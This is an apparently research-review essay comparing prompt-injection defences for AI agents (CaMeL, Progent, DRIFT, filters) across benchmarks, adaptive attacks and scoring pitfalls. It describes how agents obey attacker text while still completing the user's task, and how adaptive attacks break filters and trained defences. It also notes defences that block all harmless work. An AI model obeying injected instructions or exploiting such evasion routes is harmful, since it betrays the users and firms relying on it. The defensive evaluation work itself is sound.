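An agent can do the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so high utility under attack isn't a sign of safety. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a command line. GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, and a judge model classified it as having followed the attacker in 26.3%. By these figures, it did both in at least a fifth of the runs.

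A defence can also fail by refusing harmless work. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) pairs each harmless task with a harmful counterpart and counts a success only if the system completes the first and blocks the second. On one benchmark, an undefended group of agents completed 96.5% of the harmless tasks but passed 27.2% of the pairs. With the researchers' own defence, the figures were 92.4% and 81.5%. The defence added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful run.

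Token overhead alone can determine the choice of design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapted two designs to agents that operate a screen, and the token overhead was 1.88 times for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES. The FIDES version sends the whole history back to the planner at every step, whereas CaMeL plans once.

### How AgentDojo keeps score

Most figures in this field come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024) combined these with attackers' tasks to make 629 security test cases, and later versions have more than 900.

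In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain that ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account after each run to check whether the agent sent the attacker's email or moved the money. This is usually more dependable than having a language model read the transcript. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge model that Nguyen and colleagues used missed 24 of 60 runs in which the agent had obeyed the attacker.

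Code that scores a run can also get the result wrong. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one of the two successful attacks that CaMeL's designers recorded came from a travel task in which the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word. The benchmark counted the attack as successful because the quotation contained the text it was searching for.

### A monitor that denies everything

In one test, CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score on security, but completed none of the tasks. A monitor that refused every tool call would get the same result.

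*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 harder tasks and 560 attack cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. All 60 require the agent to change its plan after reading something, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Each new task also includes a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. The table shows results with GPT-4o and AgentDojo's standard fixed attack.

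| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI, a filter that looks for injections | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans first and lets a model approve departures | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL also scored zero on all three measures with the other three models in the main comparison. Li and colleagues blame its fixed program, which can't respond to what the agent discovers. Missing policies may also have contributed, since CaMeL needs policies written for each environment. Asking the user for confirmation is a normal way to get past a blocked call, but the researchers instructed every agent not to do it. Several of the researchers had also designed DRIFT, which did best of the designs that restrict an agent's actions.

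Still, the result is a reason for caution about AgentDojo scores. A fixed plan could be enough for a firm whose agent mostly summarises a folder and emails the summary, but not for one that wants an agent to "sort out whatever the court's website asks for".

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed attack tests a defence against text written before the test, often before the defence existed, but a real attacker can study the defence and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt in this way. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods (which need access to a model's internals) and a competition with more than 500 people.

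| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% for each |
| Training the model to resist | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the rest |
| A secret check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

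These numbers measure whether an attacker with ample time can eventually break a defence, not how likely a single hostile exhibit is to work. Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are designed to stop jailbreaks rather than injections. On a selection of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in every case.

None of the twelve designs in the study restricts an agent's actions from outside the model, as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent do. The study is strong evidence against relying on the model or a filter to recognise an attack, but it provides little evidence about external controls, such as a monitor that blocks emails to strangers.

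He and colleagues found a smaller gap when they compared seven defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged over the tests, the most successful fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive one 41.8%. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, so the choice of cases probably explains some of the difference.

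*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that did include a check outside the model. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract planted secrets from nine configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. When application code checked each reply before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attempts. This is encouraging, but a planted secret is about the easiest thing for code to detect, whereas a settlement offer can leak in a paraphrase that shares no distinctive words with the memo.

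### Progent and CaMeL against adaptive attacks

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack designed to persuade the language model that writes Progent's rules to permit a harmful call. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments and repeated everything three times.

| Environment | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
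|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The small model ignored the injections in the workspace tasks even without a defence, so those tasks don't test Progent. The averages excluding the workspace tasks are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

An attacker who understands Progent can still use the fixed attack, so Progent is no safer against that attacker, and 4.2% is a better minimum estimate of the attack's success rate than 2.6%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the request to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey it. They list further limits: one weak model, one handwritten attack, a rule-writing model just as weak as the agent, and no attack confined to actions that the rules already allow. They also work for a company that is building security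 tools on the same principle. Under the fixed attack, Progent lowered task completion from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

A larger test came out the same month. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, learning only how often each version had succeeded. They tested ten defences on five models, using 389 attack cases from three of AgentDojo's environments. These are some of the results with GPT-4o-mini:

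| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, a model that removes injections | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE, which tracks where arguments come from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

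The filters lost most of their apparent protection, while the designs that restrict actions kept theirs. Across all five models, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.5% to 7.7% of the time against Progent and at most 1.8% of the time against CaMeL. All the successes against CaMeL came from the travel tasks, where a quoted review can count as an attack, so CaMeL's true rate may be lower.

CaMeL completed only 26% to 53% of the harmless tasks, compared with 63% to 90% for undefended agents. Progent reduced task completion much less in this test than in Narisetty and colleagues' test, perhaps because GPT-4o, rather than a small model, wrote its rules. However, Progent completed fewer than 7% of AgentDyn's tasks, even with GPT-4o writing the rules.

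This attacker was weaker than Nasr and colleagues'. It didn't know which defence it faced, and it practised against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper model than the versions in the final test. Ma and colleagues therefore treat their figures for those two defences as lower bounds. Some of these researchers also designed ROPE.

Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policies, according to a rerun in *The LLMbda Calculus*. With policies off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5, whereas CaMeL blocked every attack when they were on. Two attacks of a kind that CaMeL's structure should have prevented also succeeded without policies. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, so the planner wrote a program that followed them, with a branch for every tool. This let the file's author choose the agent's actions.

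There appears to be no comparable independent test of FIDES or the signed-prompt designs, including Prompt Fencing, against adaptive attacks. The evidence for the signed-prompt designs comes from the people who designed them.

### When the user leaves the decision to a document

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. A lawyer who asks the agent to email a named file to a named person has specified everything. If the lawyer asks it to send the file to the address in a letter, one argument, the recipient's address, is left open. If the lawyer asks it to do whatever the letter requests, the action itself is left open.

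With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified cases and 54.2% of those with an open action. Filters do badly on open requests because the hostile text can look like ordinary information, rather than an instruction, in a document the user has asked the agent to act on.

Designs that restrict actions mostly avoided this pattern, but the evidence is limited because only four of the 57 user tasks left the action open, giving 24 attack cases. With one model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Progent let through attacks in 5 of those 24 cases, compared with 4 of the 127 fully specified cases.

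The law firm can reduce risk with little effort if its lawyers name the recipient and the file in the request instead of sending the agent to look for them. This also gives the monitor something definite to check.

### The same design in a different harness

A design that works with well-defined tools may not work with a command line. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents whose only tool runs shell commands. They tested both on five models, with 200 cases for each combination. Neither version measurably lowered the attack success rate for any model, and Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it.

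With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1% under Progent. This increase is hard to interpret because a spending limit cut short many of that model's runs in the main benchmark, which made it look safer than it was.

Nguyen and colleagues limit these conclusions to their own adaptations. Their version of CaMeL replaced the interpreter and quarantined model with a fixed rule that inspected each command. The scoring may also have understated the benefit. The judge model counts a run as compromised if the agent's reasoning adopts the attacker's goal, even if the monitor stopped the harmful command. Still, it is hard to write rules for free-form commands, because a shell command can send a file in many ways and has no fixed recipient field for a monitor to check, as `send_email` does.

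MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, was the only added defence that clearly helped. Its larger version lowered the attack success rate from 29.6% to 7.8%, but Nasr and colleagues broke the same defence 96% of the time. A firm that had read only the command-line test would have chosen MetaSecAlign and rejected CaMeL, but that test used fixed attacks, against which trained resistance looks best.

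Results for the same model also vary between harnesses. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in a simple research harness and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex. Only 102, or 22%, worked again. The firm therefore can't estimate its risk from a published table unless the table covers both its harness and its model.

### One attempt or a hundred

An attack success rate normally describes one attempt, but an opponent who files forty exhibits can make forty. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from coding tasks in which an automated attacker adapted its injections. If each attempt had the same chance of success and didn't depend on the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

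1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ

| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured rate climbs more slowly because some targets are harder than others. Suppose 63% of the test cases have a 7.5% chance of failing on each attempt, and the other 37% never fail. The expected rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are then 4.7%, 34% and 63%, very close to the measured ones. Other explanations could fit three numbers equally well, and a hundred more attempts might have broken some of the remaining cases. But if this explanation is right, the average is a poor guide for a particular firm, whose own set-up may be nearly immune or close to certain to fail within a few dozen attempts.

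Claude Opus 4.5 is a 2025 model, so these figures are out of date. Anthropic has released newer models, but comparable curves for them don't seem to be public. The more recent tests mostly report a single rate. Hofer and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 5% for GPT-5, another 2025 model, and a 30% rate of success within four attempts. The two figures must come from different ways of counting attempts, because four attempts with a 5% chance each would succeed at most 20% of the time.

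Repeated attempts help an attacker less when a fixed rule determines which actions are allowed. If the law firm's gateway delivers messages only to outside counsel, the hundredth attempt to email a newspaper fails just like the first. The attacker can still repeatedly try anything the rule allows, such as planting a false sentence in the summary that counsel receives.

### Faults without an attacker

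Agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. If a text-extraction tool dropped the word "not" from a scanned exhibit, the agent could report a denial as an admission even though every label, signature and grant was valid.

Testers can study such failures through fault injection, causing a fault on purpose and observing what the system does. Xu and colleagues tested lost payment confirmations and found that agents often tried to pay again. Shaw crashed a monitor's database. Shah and Kathrotia injected six kinds of fault, some hostile and some not, into 120 runs to see whether their records would reveal the faults. None of these tests gave an agent a plausible but wrong tool result and counted the harmful actions that followed, so we know little about how well the designs cope with the missing "not".

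Shah and Kathrotia collect several findings on related faults. In one study, once an earlier fact had reversed, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory. Cancelling the contradicted entries preserved accuracy. In another study, errors spread further in longer chains of agents, and blind retries repeated the same mistake. The retry result is relevant to many harnesses, which respond to a failed step by running it again.

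Checking only whether an agent completed its task can miss these problems. On a benchmark of office work that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents often produced a correct document but also took unauthorised actions.

Faults can also build on each other, as they did when a lost restriction and a saved address led to the prohibited email. According to Shah and Kathrotia, researchers have not yet tested such a chain from end to end in a single benchmark.

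### What a convincing test would include

Narisetty and colleagues set out a protocol for testing designs that restrict actions. The attacker knows the policy and optimises against it, tries to forge the origin of text, pressures the people who approve actions, and looks for information leaked through the monitor's behaviour. The testers report attack success, task completion, overhead, and how often the system asks for approval. Nasr and colleagues would add human attackers who know every detail of the defence.

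The disagreements between the existing tests suggest some further requirements:

1. Run the fixed and adaptive attacks on the same cases, and count a case as broken if either one succeeds.
2. Include tasks in which the agent has to change its plan, and some in which the user leaves the action to a document.
3. Inspect what actually changed in the mailbox or account, and have people check a sample of the verdicts.
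4. Use the harness, tools and policies that the firm will use, with at least one current model.
5. Report success after one, ten and a hundred attempts.
6. Add wrong tool results, lost replies and interrupted runs, and count harmful actions as well as unfinished tasks.
7. Give the work to people who have no defence of their own in the comparison.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds, testers need about 3,000 independent cases in which every attack fails. AgentDojo has fewer than a third as many cases, and they are not fully independent because they reuse the same 97 user tasks.
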